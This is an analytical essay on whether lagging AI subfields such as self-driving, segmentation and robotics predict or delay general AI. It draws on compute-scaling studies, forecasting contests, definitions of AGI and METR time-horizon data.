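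Later progress in language processing suggests acceleration. Cardie's estimate of 20% in 2013 amounts to one percentage point a year, which would put the subfield about 33% of the way by 2026. Kautz's estimate of 10% in 2016 implies 15% by the same year. But in 2021, systems passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, and general-purpose chatbots have since learned to translate, summarise long documents and answer open-ended questions. Figures of 15% or 33% are hard to defend, although a researcher could reasonably deny that these systems match people at everything the subfield covered in the 1990s. Kautz had mentioned a noticeable acceleration in the five years before his estimate, which Hanson's formula does not account for.

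### The cost of fewer mistakes

A different argument is based on the cost of computing power. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected results from 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. They argued that progress in all five had come from using more computing power, that the amount needed was rising too steeply for anyone to keep paying for it, and that progress would therefore slow unless researchers found much more efficient methods. On this argument, the five subfields would slow because they share a limit, not because one needs another's output.

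In theory, error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. If the network has to grow in proportion to the data, training then takes at least 4 × 4, or 16, times as much computation. On ImageNet, computation rose much faster, with the ninth power of performance, so halving the error would take 2⁹, or 512, times as much. The uncertainty range for that multiple was 128 to about 15,000.

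Thompson and colleagues also used a cruder measure of computation, based on hardware and training time, which gave a power of about 14. On that basis, reducing ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computation and cost around $100 billion. With another curve that fit the data about equally well, the same reduction would cost 10¹⁹ dollars. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, so neither is much use as a forecast of cost.

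They did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and gave the figures to show how much more efficient the methods had to become. They also estimated that three years of improvements in algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, fifteen years of improvements in algorithms alone would be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase.

By 2022 the best ImageNet systems had an error rate of about 9%. The two powers imply that reaching this rate took 9 to 31 times as much computation, which is believable. An error rate of 5% may be out of reach for a reason other than computation, because researchers at MIT estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong.

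Object detection gives a clearer test. Thompson and colleagues started from an error of 46.7% on COCO, apparently 100 minus average precision, and estimated that cutting error by a given factor takes that factor to around the 50th power in extra computation. By 2023 the best average precision was 65.9, an error of 34.1%. Their curve implied that this improvement would take several million times as much computation and cost trillions of dollars, but nobody spent anything like that. Detectors improved through better designs and by starting from networks already trained on far more pictures, so developers didn't have to repeat the general visual learning.

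The translation target, cutting error from 54.4% to 30%, was doubtful. It apparently meant scoring 70 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version. A good human translation can score lower than that when compared with another good translation of the same sentence. The extrapolated cost of a match that close is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a useful translation.

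The broader warning about spending was reasonable, since developers later used far more computing power. But much of it went into general models that made rapid progress in language, coding and mathematics. If returns on one benchmark are poor, developers can spend their money elsewhere, and a curve fitted to that benchmark can't predict the returns on that other spending.

### Self-driving cars and the winter that stayed local

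Around 2018, delays in self-driving cars persuaded some observers that the field was close to an AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest across all of AI. VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018) reprints the best-known version of this argument, a blog post by the computer vision researcher Filip Piekniewski. In a follow-up post, *AI winter* (2018), Piekniewski reported that the original had received nearly a quarter of a million views, and he took this attention as a sign of doubt about the hype.

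Piekniewski thought deep learning's weaknesses would appear first in driving, where it met the real world. Test cars with Nvidia's technology could not go ten miles without a human taking over. Tesla had promised a coast-to-coast autonomous drive that never happened, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He also argued that image classifiers had stopped gaining much from extra computing power. Some of his evidence was weaker, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng posting less often on Twitter.

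Self-driving did progress slowly. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Moore said that launching self-driving cars in the early 2020s would require human interventions to fall by more than 60% every year, and he did not believe they were falling nearly that fast. The article suggests they fell by 20% in some years and by single digits in others. Cutting interventions to a thousandth of their starting level would take seven and a half years at 60% a year, 31 years at 20%, and 135 years at 5%.

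Writers gave two reasons why slow progress in one subfield might mean slow progress in AI generally. One was that subfields share a technical weakness, because deep learning copes badly with situations unlike its training examples. The other, which Fournier-Viger (2018) raised in *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?*, was that investors might lose patience with AI if popular applications such as self-driving cars disappointed them. The British reaction to Lighthill's report is a precedent for disappointment spreading in this way. However, *AI Winter Sets In* argued in 2019 that there was little sign of a winter, because AI was already generating substantial revenue and its leading researchers knew about the shortcomings of deep learning.

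The self-driving industry did enter a winter. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) described a once-booming sector that seemed to have lost direction. Eight days later, Argo AI, a driverless-car company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, announced that it was closing. But five weeks after that, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investment in language models soared.

Investors evidently could tell the two businesses apart. A chatbot can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because the user can ignore a bad answer or ask again, while a car that mishandles one rare situation may kill someone. The same weakness in deep learning therefore delayed self-driving cars by years but hardly delayed chatbots. Piekniewski can't strictly be proved wrong, because he gave no date for the AI winter he predicted and compared it to a stock market crash, which is certain to come at some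 point. But the signs he relied on in 2018 were a poor guide to the next several years.

### Marcus and the wall

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in Nautilus by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, draws on failures in several subfields. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but by 2022 AI had not replaced a single one. A Tesla failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the road. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, and wrote that the person drinks it and dies.

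Like Dreyfus, Marcus attributed scattered failures to one cause. He thought deep learning handled cases similar to its training examples well but was unreliable with anything new. The published scaling trends measured how well models predicted words, so he expected larger models to become more fluent but not to gain real understanding. He thought deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that trustworthy AI would probably need hybrid systems that also manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as ordinary software does.

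His best example was NetHack, a 1987 computer game that generates a new dungeon for each game, so players can't memorise it. In a 2021 competition, a program based on explicit rules scored three times as high as the best deep-learning entry.

A comment quoted on Marcus's newsletter points out that OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, in March 2023, and that it was a significant advance over GPT-3. Marcus had also said in an earlier paper, in *Deep Learning*, that the method might be approaching a wall, and had cited a similar warning of his from 2012. A warning repeated for ten years will probably come true eventually, but readers can't use it to tell when progress will slow.

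Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay explained why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That claim is harder to test than a prediction of diminishing returns, and GPT-4 does not refute it, because larger models could keep improving for years and still fall short of general intelligence. But Marcus also predicted diminishing returns in the 2022 essay, and he named reasoning as one of the abilities on which scaling had begun to falter. Reasoning in mathematics and coding has improved enormously since then.

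How right Marcus was about hybrids depends on what counts as a hybrid. Developers have given language models calculators, search engines and the ability to run programs, all of which use explicit rules. They also train models with automatic checkers like those used for mathematics problems. Both practices fit his advice. But the version of Gemini that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a separate symbolic theorem prover.

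Some of his examples were also poor measures of what AI could do. Whether a hospital replaces its radiologists depends on the law, liability for mistakes and the parts of the job other than reading scans. NetHack was a fairer test. In late 2024, the best language models still made almost no progress in the game on a benchmark called BALROG, although they had become far better at mathematics and programming.

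## Do forecasting errors run the same way across subfields?

Dreyfus, Hanson and Marcus treated slow progress in some subfields as evidence about AI as a whole, but they rarely made predictions that anyone could score within a few years. Forecasting contests produce such predictions, often for several subfields at once. If slow progress in one subfield predicts slow progress in others, forecasters who overestimate progress in one should usually overestimate it in the others too.

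Forecasting errors suit this test better than raw scores because they measure how far progress differed from what people expected. Using them removes much of the shared upward trend that inflates correlations between benchmarks.

### How much should one surprise change another forecast?

Suppose a forecaster has made predictions for subfields A and B, and the result for A arrives first. If errors in each subfield average zero, and the correlation between them is r, the expected error in B is

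r × (spread of errors in B / spread of errors in A) × error in A

where "spread" means standard deviation. When both subfields have the same spread, this is simply r times the error in A. If A finishes 15 points below its forecast, the forecaster should lower the forecast for B by 10.5 points at a correlation of 0.7, but by only 1.5 points at 0.1. Even at 0.7, B remains hard to predict, because the standard deviation of its error shrinks by only 29%.

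Krakauer's average correlation of 0.71 can't serve as r, because it compares models' scores, and the formula needs the correlation between forecasting errors.

The signs of the errors give a rough estimate of that correlation without the need to compare points on different benchmarks. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, two errors with correlation r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 75% at r = 0.7 and 53% at r = 0.1. Signs can also agree because forecasters always stay too close to today's scores, in which case they will underestimate every score that rises, even if the subfields are unrelated.

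### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the frontier scores on four benchmarks for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU, the tests of competition mathematics and general knowledge. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, uses small photographs altered slightly to fool the system.

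By June 2022, the best score on MATH was 50.3%, compared with a forecast of 12.7%, and the best score on MMLU was 67.5%, compared with 57.1%. Both were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Video recognition slightly exceeded its forecast (75.3% against 73.0%), but resistance to altered images fell short (66.6% against 70.4%).

Suppose a forecaster assumed that errors in the two subfields had a correlation of 0.7 and equal spreads. Learning the altered-image result first would have led them to lower the mathematics forecast from 12.7% to 10.0%, further from the truth. Learning the mathematics result first, which beat its forecast by 37.6 points, would have led them to raise the altered-image forecast to 96.7%, which is 30 points too high. The assumption of equal spreads partly caused the second error, since the mathematics benchmark started at 6.9% and had far more room to rise.

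The mathematics result also shows that whether a forecast is too high or too low can depend on a single day. The record came from Minerva, a Google language model announced on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had announced it a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been almost six points too high instead of too low.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress in mathematics and underestimated it in general knowledge. GPT-4 set both records, with fine-tuning for mathematics on MATH and without fine-tuning on MMLU. The errors were small, but they show that a single model can fall short of a forecaster's expectations in one subject and exceed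 them in another.

Errors were more uniform in a larger 2022 tournament with 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers four AI questions: MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress was faster than expected on all four. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and experts 24.6%.

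The same forecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general habit of forecasting too little change doesn't explain their AI errors. But all four AI questions were about language and mathematics, where the best systems were mostly language models, so the agreement across them isn't evidence about vision or robotics.

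### What forecasters expected of segmentation

In early 2021, Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asked how high the record on the segmentation benchmark Pascal Context would be two years later. The median answer from 28 forecasters was 63.7%, but the result was 68.9%. In the same round, the median forecast for Cityscapes, a segmentation benchmark of street scenes, was 84.5%, almost exactly the actual result of 84.4%.

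Both questions had the same task, scoring rule and date, and excluded models trained on extra data. The middle half of the forecasts spanned 3.9 points for Pascal Context and 2.0 for Cityscapes, which gives a rough ratio of spreads for the formula. At a correlation of 0.7, the 5.2-point surprise on Pascal Context implies raising the Cityscapes forecast by 1.9 points (0.7 × (2.0/3.9) × 5.2). That would have made a nearly perfect forecast two points too high, so even within segmentation, a surprise on one benchmark was a poor guide to the other.

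Forecasters slightly underestimated the results on three earlier questions. The record on Pascal Context reached 60.5% in June 2021, when Metaculus forecasters expected 59.3%. On Cityscapes, the Metaculus median for June 2021 was 83.5% and the result was 84.3%. For January 2022, the median was 83.7% and the result was 84.4%. Forecasters seem to have stayed close to the existing record after a few quiet months, and then a new paper beat it. Segmentation didn't fall short of the median by more than a tenth of a percentage point on any of the five questions, which is odd for a subfield with a reputation for having stalled.

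Object detection also beat its forecast. For COCO in February 2023, the Metaculus community expected 62.8 and the result was 65.4. Results on several other benchmarks in that round were lower than expected. On miniImageNet, which tests recognising new kinds of object from a single example, the result was 86.1%, against a forecast of 89.9%. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, it was 87.8%, against 91.6%. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, it was 90.9%, against 91.9%.

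The WikiSQL and SQuAD records didn't change between June 2021 and February 2023, probably because researchers had lost interest in these tests or had little left to gain on them. A forecaster looking at the two scores in February 2023 might have concluded that language processing had stalled, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4.

Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the questions, published an analysis of the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of papers. Open Philanthropy found no obvious common cause behind the largest errors, as one would expect if most surprises were specific to one benchmark. It also warned that conference schedules can affect paper counts over periods as short as six months.

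### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Most of those who reported working in or studying AI had done so for five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the best scores. The forecasts were too low for Cybench's hacking challenges (62%, against a best score of 82%) and OSWorld's computer tasks (60%, against 72.6%), but too high for SWE-bench Verified's coding tasks (88%, against 80.9%).

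Coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills, so if forecasting errors run in the same direction for any pair of subfields, they should for this one. If the errors in the two had a correlation of 0.7 and equal spreads, the 7.1-point shortfall in coding would have lowered the Cybench forecast to 57%, 25 points below the result.

Respondents' reasons suggest why these errors diverged. Many thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. Some expected companies to tune their models hard for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark the companies liked to advertise. Both are guesses about how companies behave, so errors in them reveal little about how difficult another subfield is.

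Most respondents who gave an 80% interval for SWE-bench Verified had allowed for the coding shortfall, since 87% of these intervals included the result. The benchmark's faulty problems may also have held scores down. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had passed the forecast for December 2025.

Another forecast for the same benchmark was also too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The second error is hardly independent evidence, since both forecasts depended on the same models and the same 500 problems.

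The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was very close to the result of 40.7%, but that was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, AI Digest's interim update, o3 had already passed the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement. Epoch AI found that those who answered afterwards forecast slightly too high a score, so the two groups' errors nearly cancelled out. Respondents were also close on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which human experts' reference solutions score 1. They expected 1.1, and the result was 1.13.

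Other forecasters underestimated coding at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. However, a reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast implied about two. Earlier models had together solved three.

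In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks at 80% reliability, which was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, much slower than the 4.2 months that AISI had calculated from METR's data. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast, and a further 10% increase by December would exceed the experts'.

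### Counting the signs

In the table, a plus means that progress was faster than forecast and a minus that it was slower. Errors of less than one point count as 0, as does the small error on RE-Bench. The Metaculus rows include only questions scored as percentages, plus COCO, which uses a similar scale.

| Forecast for | Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | Mathematics, MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | + |
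| | General knowledge, MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | + |
| | Video, Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | + |
| | Altered images, CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | − |
| 2024 and 2025 (2022 tournament) | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Olympiad gold | Outcomes thought unlikely | All happened | + + + + |
| February 2023 (Metaculus) | Segmentation, Pascal Context | 63.7% | 68.9% | + |
| | Segmentation, Cityscapes | 84.5% | 84.4% | 0 |
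| | Detection, COCO | 62.8 | 65.4 | + |
| | One-example recognition, miniImageNet | 89.9% | 86.1% | − |
| | Database queries, WikiSQL | 91.6% | 87.8% | − |
| | Reading, SQuAD 2.0 | 91.9% | 90.9% | 0 |
| End of 2025 (AI Digest) | Coding, SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | − |
| | Hacking, Cybench | 62% | 82% | + |
| | Computer use, OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | + |
| | Mathematics, FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0 |
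| | Machine-learning problems, RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Coding, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | At least 33% | + |
| | Software, METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Open |

Excluding errors of zero, there are 21 pairs of errors from the same contest, and 12 of them (57%) have matching signs. With a correlation of 0.7, about 75% would match. Without the 2022 tournament, only 6 of the remaining 15 pairs match.

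A general tendency to forecast too low could alone explain the 57%. Of the 16 nonzero errors, 12 were underestimates. If each error independently had a 75% chance of being an underestimate, two errors would go in the same direction with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%.

The four minus signs mark benchmarks that fell short of their forecasts. They come from three contests, and in each contest at least two other benchmarks beat their forecasts. In these cases at least, lowering every other forecast after one benchmark fell short would have made several of those forecasts less accurate.

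### Too few contests, and chosen benchmarks

The 21 pairs come from only four contests covering overlapping years, and MATH and MMLU appear in two of them. One strong model can also change several results in a contest at once. Researchers would need about 29 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of telling 75% agreement from a coin toss. The number of independent observations here is probably closer to four, so these results can't rule out a substantial correlation.

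The organisers also didn't choose benchmarks at random. A contest is more interesting if people expect the scores to move. AI Digest chose tests related to AI research, most of which involve programming. Steinhardt's group had created MATH, although at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. None of the benchmarks in the table measures driving or robotics.

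Choosing benchmarks with low scores favours large positive errors, where the result is higher than the forecast. The record score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecast can be too high by no more than the rise it predicted. On MATH, the record was 6.9% and the forecast was 12.7%, so the result could be at most 5.8 points below the forecast but up to 87.3 points above it.

The same arithmetic limits what a forecaster can learn from a subfield that everyone already considers slow. If people expect no progress and there is none, the error is zero, so the formula leaves other forecasts unchanged.

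## Does the slowest subfield decide when general AI arrives?

A slow subfield can delay general AI even if it has no effect on any other subfield. Suppose nine of ten subfields reach human level in 2030 and the tenth in 2060. If general AI has to match people at everything, it arrives in 2060. If it only has to match them at most things, it arrives in 2030. People who call a stalled subfield a bottleneck are assuming that general AI has to match people at something like everything, often without realising it.

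Weak links between subfields make general AI less likely by a given date on the strict definition, which requires all ten to reach human level, and more likely on the loose one, which requires at least six. Suppose each subfield has a 90% chance of reaching human level by 2040. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, while the chance that at least six do is above 99%. If they all succeed or fail together, both chances are 90%.

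### Waiting for the last task

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, used two strict definitions of general AI. In late 2023, 1,714 researchers forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 774 forecast the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

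The 69-year gap is similar to the one in the 2016 survey. A difference in strictness can't explain it, because both questions depend on the slowest item. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suspect the framing. Before answering, the occupation group had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a job may be enough to push a forecast back by decades. The group may also have pictured more physical work, or allowed time for employers to adopt the machines despite instructions to ignore adoption.

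Predicting which subfield will be last is also hard. When respondents named a job that would resist automation, the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics. They expected AI to take 17 years to become able to wire a new house and 22 years to become able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Three years later, Rodriguez reported in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI had helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. That falls short of solving it unaided, but mathematics no longer looks like an obvious candidate for last place.

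*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also gives a strict definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human thinking into ten abilities, based on a century of research with intelligence tests, and gives each a weight of 10%. A system must score 100% to count as AGI.

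On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The score for mathematics rose from 4 out of 10 to 10, and the score for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories, and the scores for speed and for retrieving stored knowledge did not improve.

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. A straight line through their total scores reaches 100% around the start of 2029, while a line through their memory scores stays at zero. Neither line is a serious forecast, since two points can't establish a trend and a developer might suddenly add a memory system that works. But they show how an average can make a system look close to a goal that its weakest ability still keeps it from reaching.

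An average also lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead varies an exponent, p, that controls how much a weak ability lowers the overall score. GPT-5 scores 57% with p = 1, which gives the ordinary average. In the standard formula for such averages, p = 0.5 lowers this to 49%, and as p approaches zero, so does the score, because GPT-5 scores zero on one of the ten abilities.

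Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition of AGI, so slow progress in robotics can't delay AGI as they define it. Their definition does include vision, so slow progress there can cause a delay, and GPT-5 got only 4 points out of 10 for vision. But their list of visual skills covers recognising, describing and generating images, and does not mention segmentation.

### Leaving out the slow parts

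Other definitions allow more gaps. In its 2026 panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute counts a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A stall in robotics can't delay AGI by this definition, though a stall in segmentation could, but only if more than a tenth of these tasks in some occupation, perhaps photo retouching, needed better masks than AI could draw.

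The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because of that assumption, these dates are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. For the experts, an overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Their conditional forecast reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

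Excluding physical work therefore didn't make the forecast earlier than 2047, the date researchers gave in 2023 for all tasks. The comparison is loose because different people answered and the 90th percentile is a high bar.

OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". How much robotics matters under this definition depends on how one measures value. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. If the measure is wages, a system that mastered all of those jobs and nothing else would fall just short of "most". It could make up the difference by doing a little physical work or the paperwork in physical jobs, so robotics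 could lag badly without delaying AGI by much.

Some forecasters ask only when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Such a system would not need physical skills such as folding laundry.

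| Definition | Can slow robotics delay it? | Can a weak mental ability, such as memory, delay it? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Yes | Yes | 50% by 2047 |
| Every occupation | Yes | Yes | 50% by 2116 |
| Ten mental abilities | No | Yes | None |
| Non-physical occupations | No | Yes, if over 10% of the tasks in any occupation need it | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Most economically valuable work | Only slightly | Only if much of that work needs it | None |
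| Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably not | Only if AI research needs it | Likely in 2027 |

### How long could a laggard take?

METR expects the date when AI automates the economy, or its own research, to depend on the last skills it acquires. The rates METR published in 2025 allow a rough estimate of how long the delay could be. If a task takes a skilled person a month of working time, or 167 hours (10,020 minutes), an AI with a horizon of h minutes needs log₂(10,020/h) doublings of that horizon to reach it.

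| Starting horizon | Rate of doubling | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | Every 4 months | 6.6 | 27 months |
| 2 minutes | Every 4 months | 12.3 | 49 months |
| 100 minutes | 0.6 a year | 6.6 | 11 years |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The first row resembles software in mid-2025 and the second resembles computer use. The third is an imaginary subfield that starts level with software but improves as slowly as Tesla's driving software. General AI would arrive in late 2027 if it needed only the first subfield, but in 2036 if it needed all three.

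A low starting point delays a subfield much less than a slow rate of improvement does. A subfield that starts 50 times lower but improves at the same pace is about 23 months behind, whatever the target. The delay from a slow rate grows with the length of the task. The third subfield would be three years behind the first on an eight-hour task and nearly nine years behind on a month-long one. Forecasters should find out whether a lagging subfield is improving slowly or only started lower.

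Software has since progressed faster than the illustration projected. The first row would have reached 5.6 hours by February 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, although Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If it continued to double at that rate from 40 hours, models would be able to do month-long tasks around the middle of 2027.

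AI has also improved at computer use. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but doesn't specify whether this includes partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% without partial credit and 54.8% with it, so it is unclear how much of the gap has closed.

Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for computer use, a system that starts at 2 minutes could pass its first four doublings quickly. If those took no time, the figure in the second row would fall from 49 months to about 34.

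The AI Futures Project now relies less on time horizons for a different reason. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### What is still missing?

In May 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, yet people still wrote their own ten-minute emails. Ho (2025) gives three main reasons in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, one of which is that time horizons apply only to the kind of task that researchers measured. By one rough calculation, computers of the early 1990s had a time horizon of hours or days in chess.

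Another reason is that many jobs need far more than 50% reliability. On METR's curve, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut an hour-long horizon to about 15 minutes. Extending the curve to 99% would cut it to less than a minute, although METR has too little data at that level to check. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as those at lower reliability. If so, and if horizons double every four months, as in the first row of the table, a horizon 100 times shorter means a delay of 27 months.

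The third reason is missing context. To answer an email about a project, an assistant may need to know what two people agreed over lunch and which opportunities its user would turn down. A better model alone would not supply this. Somebody would have to record the conversation, deal with the privacy problems and persuade colleagues to accept being recorded. This bottleneck lies outside the subfields of AI, so no benchmark results would reveal it.

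Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks the gap is more basic. He has argued for years that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of how the physical world behaves, and that more text won't provide them. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read. He favours systems that learn, largely from video, to predict what will happen next in the world.

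The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues partly fit LeCun's view. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, as he would expect. But scores for reasoning, which includes planning, rose from 0 to 7 points in under three years, and GPT-5 is still a language model. If LeCun is right about the physical world, robotics and driving would suffer most. Mathematics and coding could keep improving without an understanding of the physical world, as they have so far.

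Erdil also expects a long wait, but mostly for economic reasons. In April 2025 his median estimate was that automating all remote work would take about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would take ten. He estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. Revenue at the chip maker Nvidia would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past percentage rate. He expected that growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

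Erdil's argument about missing abilities starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are easy for people, such as seeing and moving, are hard for computers. Evolution has had a long time to improve those skills, so human brains do them efficiently. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil puts the advantage at about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for online research. As AI takes on the tasks people do best, he expects it to need as much computing power as the brains it replaces, which is partly why those tasks would come last. At current trends, that much computing power would be available in about 20 years.

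### Can automated research speed up the laggards?

The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter wait because it thinks the lagging subfields won't stay slow. AI would learn to code and do AI research first, and the automated researchers would then work on whatever AI still did badly. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published these forecasts in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

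Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence is METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

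Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, something else must be limiting progress. Suppose AI speeds up 45% of the work 12-fold and leaves the other 55% unchanged. The whole then takes 0.55 + 0.45/12, or 59%, of the original time, so it is 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast. But the employees may have overestimated their gains, and the remaining 55% could shrink as AI learns to do more of it.

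Rodriguez adds that the doubled pace applies to tasks that are easy to measure, and that Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. AI was already advancing quickly on most easily measured tasks, so faster progress on them is weak evidence that the slower subfields have sped up.

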